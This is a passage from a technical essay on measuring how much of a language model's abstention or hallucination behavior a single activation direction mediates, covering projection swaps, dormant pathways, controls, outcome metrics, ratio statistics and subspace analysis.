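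### Choosing the layer and the token

The value along a direction is a separate mediator at each layer and token. In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for this information at many sites using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent to make swaps along it produce the intended output. At the last token, swaps produced the intended name about 11% of the time in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. Swaps at earlier tokens almost never worked.

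For the question about Wilson Brown, the main choice is whether to swap at the last token of the name or the last token of the prompt. A swap at the name can affect everything that later tokens retrieve from it, including any birth date. A swap at the end of the prompt comes after some of that retrieval, so it misses information that has already reached the last token by other routes. The better site can also depend on the model and task. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to change the next word from "he" to "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that". In Qwen2.5-7B, intervening at the noun rarely worked.

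Later layers can also rewrite a reading after the experimenter has changed it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change of c at one layer becomes, at a later layer,

c + the sum of v·Δo over the layers in between,

where Δo is how much the intervention changed a layer's output. The sum can reinforce the change or cancel it. Even when it is zero, later layers may add the information again from elsewhere.

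Suppose the reading at layer 10 is m₁₀ = 1 + 2u. Attention heads then attend back to the name and add 4u, so the reading at layer 20 is m₂₀ = m₁₀ + 4u. The margin is 8 − 2m₂₀, which is 6 for James and −6 for Brown.

| Swap on the Brown prompt | m₁₀ | m₂₀ | Margin | Fraction of 12 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | −6 | – |
| At layer 10 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 33% |
| At layer 20 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 100% |
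| At every layer from 10 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 100% |

The layer 10 result means that a third of the effect has reached the direction by that layer, not that the direction carries only a third of the effect. If a later layer also undid half of any change to m₁₀, the layer 10 swap would recover only 17%.

Intervening at every layer prevents this rewriting, but the mediator is then the whole series of readings. When steering is applied at every layer, the additions also accumulate. Adding αv at each of 11 layers raises the final reading by 11α, not counting how later layers respond to the earlier additions. Swaps and ablations don't accumulate because they set the reading anew at each layer.

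### One step or every generated token

Changing only the prompt's activations can still affect the whole reply, because later tokens attend to the prompt. Changing them is enough to test effects on the commit-abstain margin, which the experimenter measures before the reply begins. Intervening at every generated token tests a different mediator, which includes what the model computes while writing.

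Swapping is harder to extend to generated tokens than steering or ablation, which extend easily. Once one run has produced "He was born" and the other "I don't know", their tokens no longer correspond, so there is no natural choice of value from the source run to swap in at the fourth token of the reply. One solution is to score fixed replies. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) take the model's replies to two contrasting prompts, patch one attention head, and subtract the log-probability of the original reply from that of the contrasting one.

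Their formula uses only the patched run, which is enough to rank heads because the unpatched difference is the same for all of them. Calculating a mediated fraction also requires the unpatched runs. Suppose the difference is −40 for the original prompt, −30 after the patch, and +20 for the contrasting prompt. The indirect effect is then 10 and the total effect is 60, so the fraction is 17%. As Wang and Veitch point out, this outcome measure is also limited because a model may assign a higher probability to one fixed reply than to another and still write neither, since both are improbable.

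### The dormant pathway

Even at a well-chosen site, a swap can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains how. Suppose one component of a network has the state (x₁, x₂). The first number is 1 for a known name and −1 for an unknown one, but later layers don't read it. They do read x₂, but x₂ is 0 on every prompt. The component mediates nothing, so replacing its whole state (1, 0) with (−1, 0) leaves the output unchanged.

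Now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2 instead. The reading is 1/√2 for the known name and −1/√2 for the unknown one, so c = −√2. The new state is

(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

Since x₂ is now −1, the output changes. The swap used the difference in x₁, which does not affect the output, to set x₂, which normally does not vary. Makelov and colleagues call the x₁ direction causally disconnected and the x₂ direction dormant.

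The longer first version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), adds a working path from input to output. The state is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the network copies x to its output through the third number. When x = 1, replacing the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for x = −1 changes the state to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, the same as if the input had been −1. An experimenter would report a mediated fraction of 100% for a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation.

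The same thing can happen inside an MLP. A typical MLP expands each vector to four times its length and then multiplies it by an output matrix that shrinks it back. At least three-quarters of the expanded space's dimensions are therefore disconnected, because the matrix maps them to zero. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. They split the direction into a disconnected part and a part that can affect the output, and compared it with a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the three heads that copy the right name.)

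The first figure in each cell is the drop in the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of its normal preference. The figure in brackets is how often the prediction flipped.

| What they swapped | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part that can affect the output | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
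| Only the disconnected part | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Everything at the site | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

These percentages are not mediated fractions. The two prompts in each pair have the same right answer, so changing the whole prompt has almost no total effect to divide by. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual stream direction's. Swapping the whole MLP slightly raises the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, and adding its effect to the real MLP's output lowered that preference even more than the original direction had.

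### The reply

Wu and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reveal something about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions would also rule out good directions.

Their example is the third number in the network with state (x, 0, x), which carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input changes from 1 to 5, a swap along (0, 0, 1) raises the output from 1 to 5, but using (0, 0.4, 0.2) raises it only to 1.8. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect and appears to be an illusion.

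But (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, and a projection swap requires a direction of length one. Rescaling it to that length gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. By the swap formula, rescaling therefore makes the discrepancy smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote. The deceptive direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because its relevant part points the same way. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output number. The GPT-2 result still holds, since Wu and colleagues report that the original code did rescale.

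A better argument for their side is that the choice of coordinates matters. In the two-number example, swapping along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1), which changes the output by the same amount as the first swap but with the opposite sign. One could therefore describe the component as having two active directions that always cancel, instead of one disconnected and one dormant. The 2023 version of the paper concedes that cancellation is possible, but argues that such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and calls this implausible. That seems right, but it relies on outside knowledge about which components matter, which no swap along a single direction could provide.

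Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They show that measuring an effect as a percentage of the logit difference can exaggerate it. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had also made GPT-2 XL give wrong locations for landmarks, using a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so it could succeed without representing anything general.

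Despite these objections, Makelov and colleagues are still right that a swap can have a large effect along a direction that normally mediates nothing. The objections about metrics and overfitting also hold, so a study should test a trained direction on new prompts and count changed replies as well as changes in the margin. Neither side's evidence shows that projection swaps are useless. The difference of means avoids the problem Makelov and colleagues describe, because a dormant number has the same average for both classes and so contributes nothing to μ₁ − μ₀.

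### Activations outside their normal range

Intervening with the difference of means can still activate a normally silent part of the network when the units are nonlinear. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct an example with two natural states for class A and two for class B. The state feeds into three units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative, and a positive total output means class A. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero on all four natural states.

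One of the B states is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the two gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the third unit's input 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The total is now positive, but only because of the third unit, which no natural state activates.

A projection swap along the same direction does better here. It adds only two-thirds of the difference to this B state, because that is enough to match the reading of the A states, and the third unit stays silent. For the other B state, it adds four-thirds. These are the totals:

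| | Natural A states | B states after steering | B states after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.25 | 0.5, all from the silent unit | 0 |
| Second case | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Unmodified B states have a total of 0, so steering at the natural dose appears to recover 100% of the effect. Two-thirds of that recovery comes from the silent unit. The swap recovers 67% of the effect without activating that unit.

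Swaps can also produce activations outside the normal range. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 41% farther from the center than the farthest natural point. Grant and colleagues found such shifts in all three common techniques they tested, including mean-difference patching and a version of DAS. They consider a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and potentially misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway doesn't undermine the claim that a direction *can* make a model abstain, but it does undermine the claim that the direction normally does so.

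For trained directions, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each altered activation toward the average of natural activations that have the intended features. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and they had no reliable way to tell the two apart.

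Liu and Chen tested whether distance from normal activations could separate genuine successes from misleading ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, designed so that no test prompt would activate them, and then checked which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. Distance to the nearest natural activation identified these misleading successes poorly. On the "he" or "she" task, its AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. This is probably because a hidden pathway lets a small intervention change the model's decision.

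A downstream check worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check identified the misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

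In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed the check, even though the mean-difference interventions used up to five times the natural dose. This is reassuring about individual neurons, but the check would miss nearly all unnatural combinations. Training a direction for its effect is riskier. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successful interventions on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. These interventions were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to the problem, so intervening there does not fully prevent it.

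### Controls

The first control is to patch the whole site. If patching the direction has a strong effect and patching the whole site has none, the effect may come from a dormant pathway or from parts that normally cancel. It is less worrying if the direction's effect is only modestly larger than the whole site's, since the site may also carry information that works against the direction. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the residual stream direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and the direction still passed the other tests.

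A control that uses a random direction should change the activation by as much as the real swap does, and matching the length of the two direction vectors doesn't ensure this. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the difference between two activations, so a swap along it would move one activation only about 2% of the way toward the other. That would almost certainly have no effect, which would make the candidate direction look good by comparison. A fair control adds cr, where r is a random unit vector and c is the change that the real swap made on the same prompt. A stricter control uses the difference between two groups of known names, because later layers are more likely to respond to a direction that naturally varies.

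Experiments that intervene at selected sites need a control that intervenes at random ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered selected attention heads in Qwen-14B with the difference of means to make the model less sycophantic. Success averaged 0.78 when they selected heads by activation patching and 0.64 when they selected them at random, so most of the success did not depend on knowing which heads mattered. Selection made more difference for inducing refusals, where the averages were 0.46 and 0.25.

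A dose is easiest to judge on a plot of the behavior against α that also marks the natural range of readings. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that success rose with the dose, leveled off and then fell. Very large doses also weaken everything else in the activation, because transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used a push roughly twice as long as the activation. If a push of that size is perpendicular to the activation, the total length grows by a factor of about √5, and rescaling shrinks every other feature to about 45% of its usual strength. A change in behavior could then come from weakening those features instead of from the direction itself.

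The remaining controls test for side effects. Wang and Veitch scored replies for informativeness as well as truthfulness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. They also measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities overall. A study of abstention should check whether the model still answers questions about known names, whether those answers are right, and whether its replies are fluent. Suppose a swap lowers abstention on unknown names from 80% to 40%, but a quarter of the replies that replace abstentions are gibberish. The total indirect effect on abstention is then 40 points, but confabulation has risen by only 30 points.

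## Turning model runs into a reported fraction

After the four runs, an experimenter still has to choose how to measure the outcome, how to combine results from many pairs of questions, and which direction, layer and token to report. These choices can move the reported fraction from 0% to 100% for the same model.

### Margin, probability or text

Suppose the commit-abstain margin is 4 for a known name and −1 for an unknown one, a total effect of 5 units. Suppose also that the direction carries 3 of those units, other routes carry 2, and the two contributions add. Inserting the unknown-name reading into the known-name run lowers the margin from 4 to 1. Restoring the known-name reading in the unknown-name run raises it from −1 to 2. Both changes are 3 units out of 5, so the direction mediates 60% of the effect on the margin.

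If a model always writes its highest-scoring token, it answers whenever the margin is positive. It keeps answering after the insertion, so the fraction for behavior is 0%. After the restoration it switches from abstaining to answering, so the fraction is 100%. The probability of abstaining gives a third pair of results. If the model chooses only between the best answering token and the best abstaining one, that probability is 1/(1 + e^margin).

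| | Margin | Probability of abstaining | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 4 | 2% | Answers |
| Known name, unknown-name reading | 1 | 27% | Answers |
| Unknown name, known-name reading | 2 | 12% | Answers |
| Unknown name | −1 | 73% | Abstains |
| **Pure indirect fraction** | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| **Total indirect fraction** | 60% | 86% | 100% |

The routes add perfectly in the margin. The threshold at zero creates the entire +100-point interaction in the replies, so the replies alone look like the output of an AND circuit. An interaction in abstention rates is therefore weak evidence about how components connect, unless it also appears in the margin.

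Averaging over many questions makes the threshold less abrupt. If the margins of different questions vary around these values with a standard deviation of 2, the abstention rates give fractions of 43% and 80%. With a standard deviation of 5, they give 57% and 64%. So a fraction based on abstention rates depends partly on how close the questions are to the threshold.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences when searching for important components because each component adds to the logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They consider yes-or-no measures better suited to a final check. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure affected results when MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL were patched on factual prompts. A ratio of how strongly the effect concentrated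 on the last token of the subject was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference.

The margin can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can look like a success, because it makes the scores more equal. In the example above, damage that reduced the known-name margin from 4 to 0 would look like 80% of the effect. Checking the answering and abstaining scores separately helps catch this. Steering can also favor particular tokens regardless of their meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), researchers reassigned the identifiers that stood for each answer in five ways. Steering kept pushing toward the identifiers in their original positions, while its effect on the intended meaning changed with the assignment. Researchers studying abstention could run a similar test by asking the model to write "unknown" instead of "I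 don't know". *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends reporting probabilities alongside logits, partly because they show whether the model was likely to write the compared tokens at all.

Judged text is the measure closest to what users see. Itai and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, decide whether each reply was an abstention. Suppose the judge misses a fraction a of abstentions and mistakes a fraction b of answers for abstentions. A true abstention rate p is then measured as b + (1 − a − b)p. If a and b are the same in all four runs, every difference between runs shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio, but errors that differ between runs do not cancel. In the invented example, abstention is 80% for unknown names, 40% after the swap and 10% for known names. If the swap also turns another 10% of replies into gibberish that the judge counts as abstention,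 the total indirect fraction falls from 57% to 43%.

The margin is the better outcome for studying the mechanism, while judged text is better for predicting what users will get. Both come from the same runs, so reporting both takes little extra work.

### Why the ratio misbehaves

A fraction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Here are three invented pairs of questions:

| Pair | Indirect effect | Total effect | Fraction |
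|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 500% |

The mean of the three ratios is 185%, while the ratio of the means is 6/18.2, or 33%. The ratio of the means is almost always the better summary because it weights each pair by its total effect, so the pair on which the name hardly mattered has little influence.

Calculating a ratio for each pair also requires special handling of zero and negative denominators. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a score for each example that replaces a denominator of zero with 1 and divides by the denominator's absolute value. Without the absolute value, a patch could score well by making a wrong model more wrong. But if a mediated fraction were calculated this way, any pair whose total effect was negative and fully mediated would get −100% instead of 100%.

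Dropping pairs with small total effects changes the claim, because the fraction then describes only questions on which the exposure worked. If the experimenter selects pairs by sampled replies, some will pass by luck, so the experimenter should use new samples for the measurements.

Opposing effects can push the fraction below 0% or above 100% even when the denominator is large, and whether they do can depend on which outcome is measured. In the invented example, the swap raises confabulation on unknown names from 20% to 60%. If the model also gives false answers for 5% of known names, an unknown name raises false answers by 15 points in total, but the indirect effect is 20 − 60 = −40 points. The same runs therefore give a fraction of 57% for abstention and −267% for false answers. Saying that the direction "explains 57% of hallucination" would be badly misleading here, because the direction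 suppresses confabulation, which missing knowledge causes through other routes.

Effects in different subgroups can also cancel when they are averaged. Suppose unknown players raise abstention by 30 points, 24 of them through the direction, while unknown songs lower it by 20 points, 2 of them through the direction. The fractions are 80% for players and 10% for songs. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each, the average indirect effect is 11 points and the average total effect is 5 points, so the pooled fraction is 220%.

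Less visible subgroups are common. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts from earlier research on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They judged that 510 of the model's correct answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as guessing that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. When they separated the cases, mid-layer MLPs mattered most for real recall, while late MLPs at the last token played a critical role in shortcuts and guesses. If a set of "known" names mixes recall with good guesses, the average fraction could therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

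### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers met these difficulties decades ago. Trials of heart drugs take years, so researchers would like to measure something quicker, such as cholesterol, in place of heart attacks. They call this stand-in a surrogate endpoint. The statistician Prentice had proposed that a valid surrogate should leave the treatment with no remaining effect on the disease once the analyst adjusts for it. But failing to detect a remaining effect is weak evidence that none exists. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed estimating the proportion explained:

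1 − (adjusted treatment effect / unadjusted treatment effect).

They applied it to a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect on heart disease was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol reduced it to −0.131. Cholesterol therefore explained 49.8% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%. The interval was so wide because the total effect was only about 2.1 standard errors from zero.

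Freedman and colleagues concluded that useful estimates need a total effect of at least 4 standard errors, and even that allows only modest claims. Suppose a surrogate explains the entire effect, and the adjusted and unadjusted estimates have a correlation of 0.9. With a total effect of 4 standard errors, a study has a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three-quarters. At 8 standard errors, the chance of showing at least three-quarters is still only 73%.

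Large samples are easy to collect from language models, but the rule still matters for models that rarely abstain. If a model abstains on 6% of unknown names and 2% of known ones, the total effect in 100 pairs is only about 2 standard errors from zero, much as in the cholesterol trial.

Later critics objected to the measure itself. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, show that the "proportion" can take any value. In a simple version of one of their examples, treatment raises both the surrogate S and the outcome T by 1, and the same random error e affects both:

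S = Z + e/λ and T = Z + e,

where Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Substituting for e gives T = λS + (1 − λ)Z. The adjusted treatment effect is 1 − λ, so the proportion explained is λ. It could be 50% or 200%, although treatment and surrogate together predict the outcome perfectly in both cases. A projection swap avoids this particular problem because it sets the reading directly. It doesn't avoid the small denominators.

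*Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers* (2020) notes that a variable can be a good surrogate even if the treatment doesn't work through it. Similarly, a monitor can use a direction that predicts hallucination without mediating it.

Molenberghs and colleagues recommend combining many trials to see how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the disease. A language-model study could similarly plot the indirect effect against the total effect for each kind of question. Reporting a single fraction would be justified only if the points fell along a straight line through the origin.

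### Which uncertainty to report

The questions in a study are a sample of those the experimenter could have asked, and repeating them with new random seeds doesn't measure the uncertainty from that choice of questions. Itai and colleagues tested 128 pairs per type of abstention, sampled each reply three times, and reported the standard deviation across the three runs. If the model always abstained on half the questions and never on the rest, that standard deviation would be zero, but the standard error from having only 128 questions would still be 4.4 percentage points.

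A bootstrap over questions gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of means. The experimenter draws pairs at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each draw of a pair must include all four of its runs, with all their random seeds.

Suppose the total effect on abstention is 70 of 100 pairs and the indirect effect is 40 of those 70. The fraction is then 57%, with an interval of roughly 46% to 69%. If many pairs share a name, the experimenter should draw names instead of pairs. The same applies to question wording. A study with 1,000 names but a single frame, "When was the player ___ born?", gives little evidence about other wordings.

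If the total effect is near zero in some bootstrap samples, the interval may become enormous. Freedman and colleagues used an alternative called Fieller's method, whose interval includes every fraction f for which

indirect effect − f × total effect

does not differ significantly from zero. This interval can be unbounded, which is an honest result when the data can't rule out a total effect of zero. Romanescu (2026), in *Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference*, derives exact distributions for the fraction mediated, but only for linear models with a known causal order.

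### Choosing on one set of questions and measuring on another

Reporting only the layer with the highest estimate inflates the fraction. Suppose a direction's true fraction is 30% at each of 36 layers and every estimate has a standard error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 36 estimates would average about 43%. In practice, much of the error is shared across layers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but picking the token and extraction method the same way adds to it.

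Itai and colleagues plotted their dose curves at the layer where steering had the largest effect. They apparently used the test questions to choose that layer, so the curves may somewhat overstate the effect. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) chose the layer and steering strength on validation questions, then measured success on other questions. A projection swap does not require choosing a steering strength.

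The inflation can be negligible. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for correct answers with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer and number of dimensions on inner subsets of the data and measures performance on outer ones. The estimated bias in AUC was +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another. A mediated fraction is a ratio and tends to be noisier than an AUC, so this result is only weak evidence that its inflation would also be small.

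Three sets of questions are enough for most studies: one to find the direction, one to choose the layer and token, and one to measure the fraction. To include uncertainty about the direction, the experimenter can repeat the whole procedure with different training questions.

### One direction or a subspace

A direction with a mediated fraction of 40% might be one of many that share the work, or it might carry nearly everything available at its site. To find out, the experimenter can swap k directions at once:

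h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_source − h),

where the k columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one. With k = 1, this is the ordinary projection swap. With k equal to the full number of dimensions, it replaces the whole activation. Plotting the fraction against k gives curves like these invented ones for a model with 2,560 dimensions:

| Directions swapped | Result if one direction dominates | Result if a subspace shares the work | Shuffled labels | Random directions |
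|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 43% | 31% | 8% | 0% |
| 50 | 45% | 44% | 30% | 1% |
| 2,560 (full site) | 46% | 46% | 46% | 46% |

The full-site patch measures how much of the effect passes through the chosen layer and token. In the first column of results, this is 46%, and one direction accounts for 40 of those 46 points. The other 54% lies elsewhere in the network, so adding directions at this site can't recover it. As directions are added, the curve can also rise above the full-site value and fall again if some directions work against the effect.

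For the shuffled-label baseline, the experimenter swaps the "known" and "unknown" labels in a random half of the pairs and extracts directions again. This is a stricter control than random directions. Both baselines need the same number of directions, k, as the candidate, since swapping more directions changes more of the activation. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), patching restored more performance as the number of dimensions grew, but the chosen subspaces consistently outperformed random ones of the same size.

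The order of the directions also matters. One method is to subtract each known-name activation from its unknown-name partner and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average difference, which can remove the direction of interest. This may be why, in one of Wang and colleagues' two models, SVD gave effective control of safety refusals and PCA did not.

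Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensional if using more directions improves control up to t directions and then stops helping, both when they add the directions and when they remove them. They tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions. One was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five were not enough when they instructed the models to refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing directions had little effect on these instructed refusals. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing three or more made the replies less coherent, which lowered the score because only coherent replies counted as successes. Neither kind of refusal comes from missing knowledge, so "I don't know" replies could depend on a different number of directions.

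Wang and colleagues' two interventions also differ in how many dimensions they change, which affects the curve. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding a fixed combination of directions moves every activation along one line. Their additive steering with k = 5 therefore searches for the best single vector within five dimensions, while their ablation removes all five. A swap is k-dimensional because the amount along each direction depends on the two prompts. Several different single directions controlled safety refusals about equally well, so a curve that levels off at k = 1 doesn't show that the direction is unique.

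Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions for swapping between correct and incorrect answers in five models. Performance peaked between one and five dimensions. They rightly note that steering along a single direction or erasing it could not have established this limit. But they measured performance as an AUC, so the peak does not show what share of the effect those dimensions account for. In four of the models, performance was lower at 32 dimensions, which may reflect overfitting.

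Studies sometimes count dimensions by variance instead. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the participation ratio,

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴,

where σᵢ² is proportional to the variance along direction i. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and 2 when two directions share it equally. None of the models, which describe images, had a hallucination signal close to one-dimensional. But if later layers read only one of two equally variable directions, the participation ratio is 2 and the mediation curve still levels off at k = 1. The paper's interventions are more direct evidence. Two single-direction methods changed hallucination rates by averages of 4.1 and 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for rescaling the same components.

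A reported share also needs a clear denominator. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 94.3% of steering effects were concentrated in 26.7% of activation dimensions. The denominator of that 94.3% is the effect of steering, not the effect of an unknown name.

### Long answers

The commit-abstain margin covers only the moment just before the reply begins, so it can miss what the model does later. For example, a model writing a biography of Wilson Brown might open with a harmless sentence, invent a birthplace in the next, and then admit that it doesn't know his statistics. Models that reason in writing before answering raise a similar problem, because their first token starts the reasoning whether they go on to answer or abstain.

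Itai and colleagues mainly ran their model in this reasoning mode. In one example, steering led the model to write in its reasoning that a question was ambiguous, and its final answer then asked the user to clarify. Steering may therefore have changed the answer partly by changing the written reasoning. An experimenter can measure the rest of the effect by supplying the same reasoning text in every run and taking the margin where the final answer begins. If the model writes its own reasoning, the measurement includes both parts.

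The fixed-reply scores that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use can depend mostly on wording. Suppose two biographies differ by 60 units of log-probability, and 12 of those units come from the tokens that state or withhold the birthplace. A swap that shifts the difference from the other tokens by 30 units and leaves the 12 unchanged gives a fraction of 50%, even though it doesn't affect whether the model invents a birthplace. Scoring only the tokens that state a claim or admit ignorance avoids this problem.

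The fraction also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose a biography has ten places where the model could admit that it doesn't know something. At each place, it independently does so with a probability of 20% for an unknown name, 10% after the swap and 2% for a known name. The fraction per place is 10/18, or 56%. The shares of biographies with at least one admission are 89%, 65% and 18% respectively, which gives a fraction of 34%. Real claims are not independent, since an invented team in one sentence makes an invented season in the next more likely. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole questions rather than individual claims.

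### What a study should report

- The names, the question wordings and the rule for calling a name known.
- The direction, layer and tokens, and which questions the experimenter used to choose each.
- The average outcome of all four runs, on the margin and in judged text.
- The total, pure indirect and total indirect effects in their original units.
- Each fraction as a ratio of means, with an interval from a bootstrap over questions.
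- The number of questions, wordings and random seeds, and any pairs left out.
- Separate fractions for different kinds of name and question.
- The full-site patch and the curve by number of directions, with shuffled-label and random baselines.
- The rates of abstention, false answers and incoherent replies, and the judge's error rates on both altered and unaltered runs.
- For long answers, the unit of counting and whether the written reasoning was free to change.

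## Truth directions and the normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark reported something close to a mediated fraction for truth. They pushed language models along a candidate truth direction and scored how much the models' verdicts on statements changed. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means that the push closed the whole gap between false and true statements. For a 13-billion-parameter model, their best direction scored 0.85 when they pushed false statements toward "true" and 0.97 when they pushed true statements toward "false".

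*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a method for steering models toward truth through selected attention heads, which Wang and Veitch later retested. The paper also suggested that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that produces truthful text. Marks and Tegmark ran a stricter test by measuring each direction's effect on a kind of statement they had not used to find it.

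### Finding the directions

Their datasets consist of short statements that the models very likely had the knowledge to judge as true or false, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Some are about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or which of two numbers is larger. Others negate such statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". Another dataset, from their probing experiments, contains passages that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely.

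Marks and Tegmark decided where to intervene by patching whole activations between matched prompts. Each prompt contained two labeled examples followed by a statement to label, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Activations at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and at the statement's last word and full stop affected the output. They chose to study the last word and full stop, where the model seems to summarize the whole statement.

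LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of their three models, showed this summary for city statements but not for Spanish translations, which they later used to test every direction. If shifting an activation along a direction works where patching the whole activation does little, the shift may be using a dormant pathway, so the 70B scores need more caution than the 13B ones.

They extracted directions from statements presented without the labeled examples, using logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search. In the two larger models, the directions worked well as classifiers on other kinds of statements. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons that used both "larger" and "smaller" correctly classified over 95% of the Spanish translations.

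### The score and the results

Let D be the probability that the model's next token is "TRUE" minus the probability that it is "FALSE". D_T and D_F are its averages over true and false statements, and D_F* is the average over false statements after the push. The score for turning false into true is

(D_F* − D_F) / (D_T − D_F).

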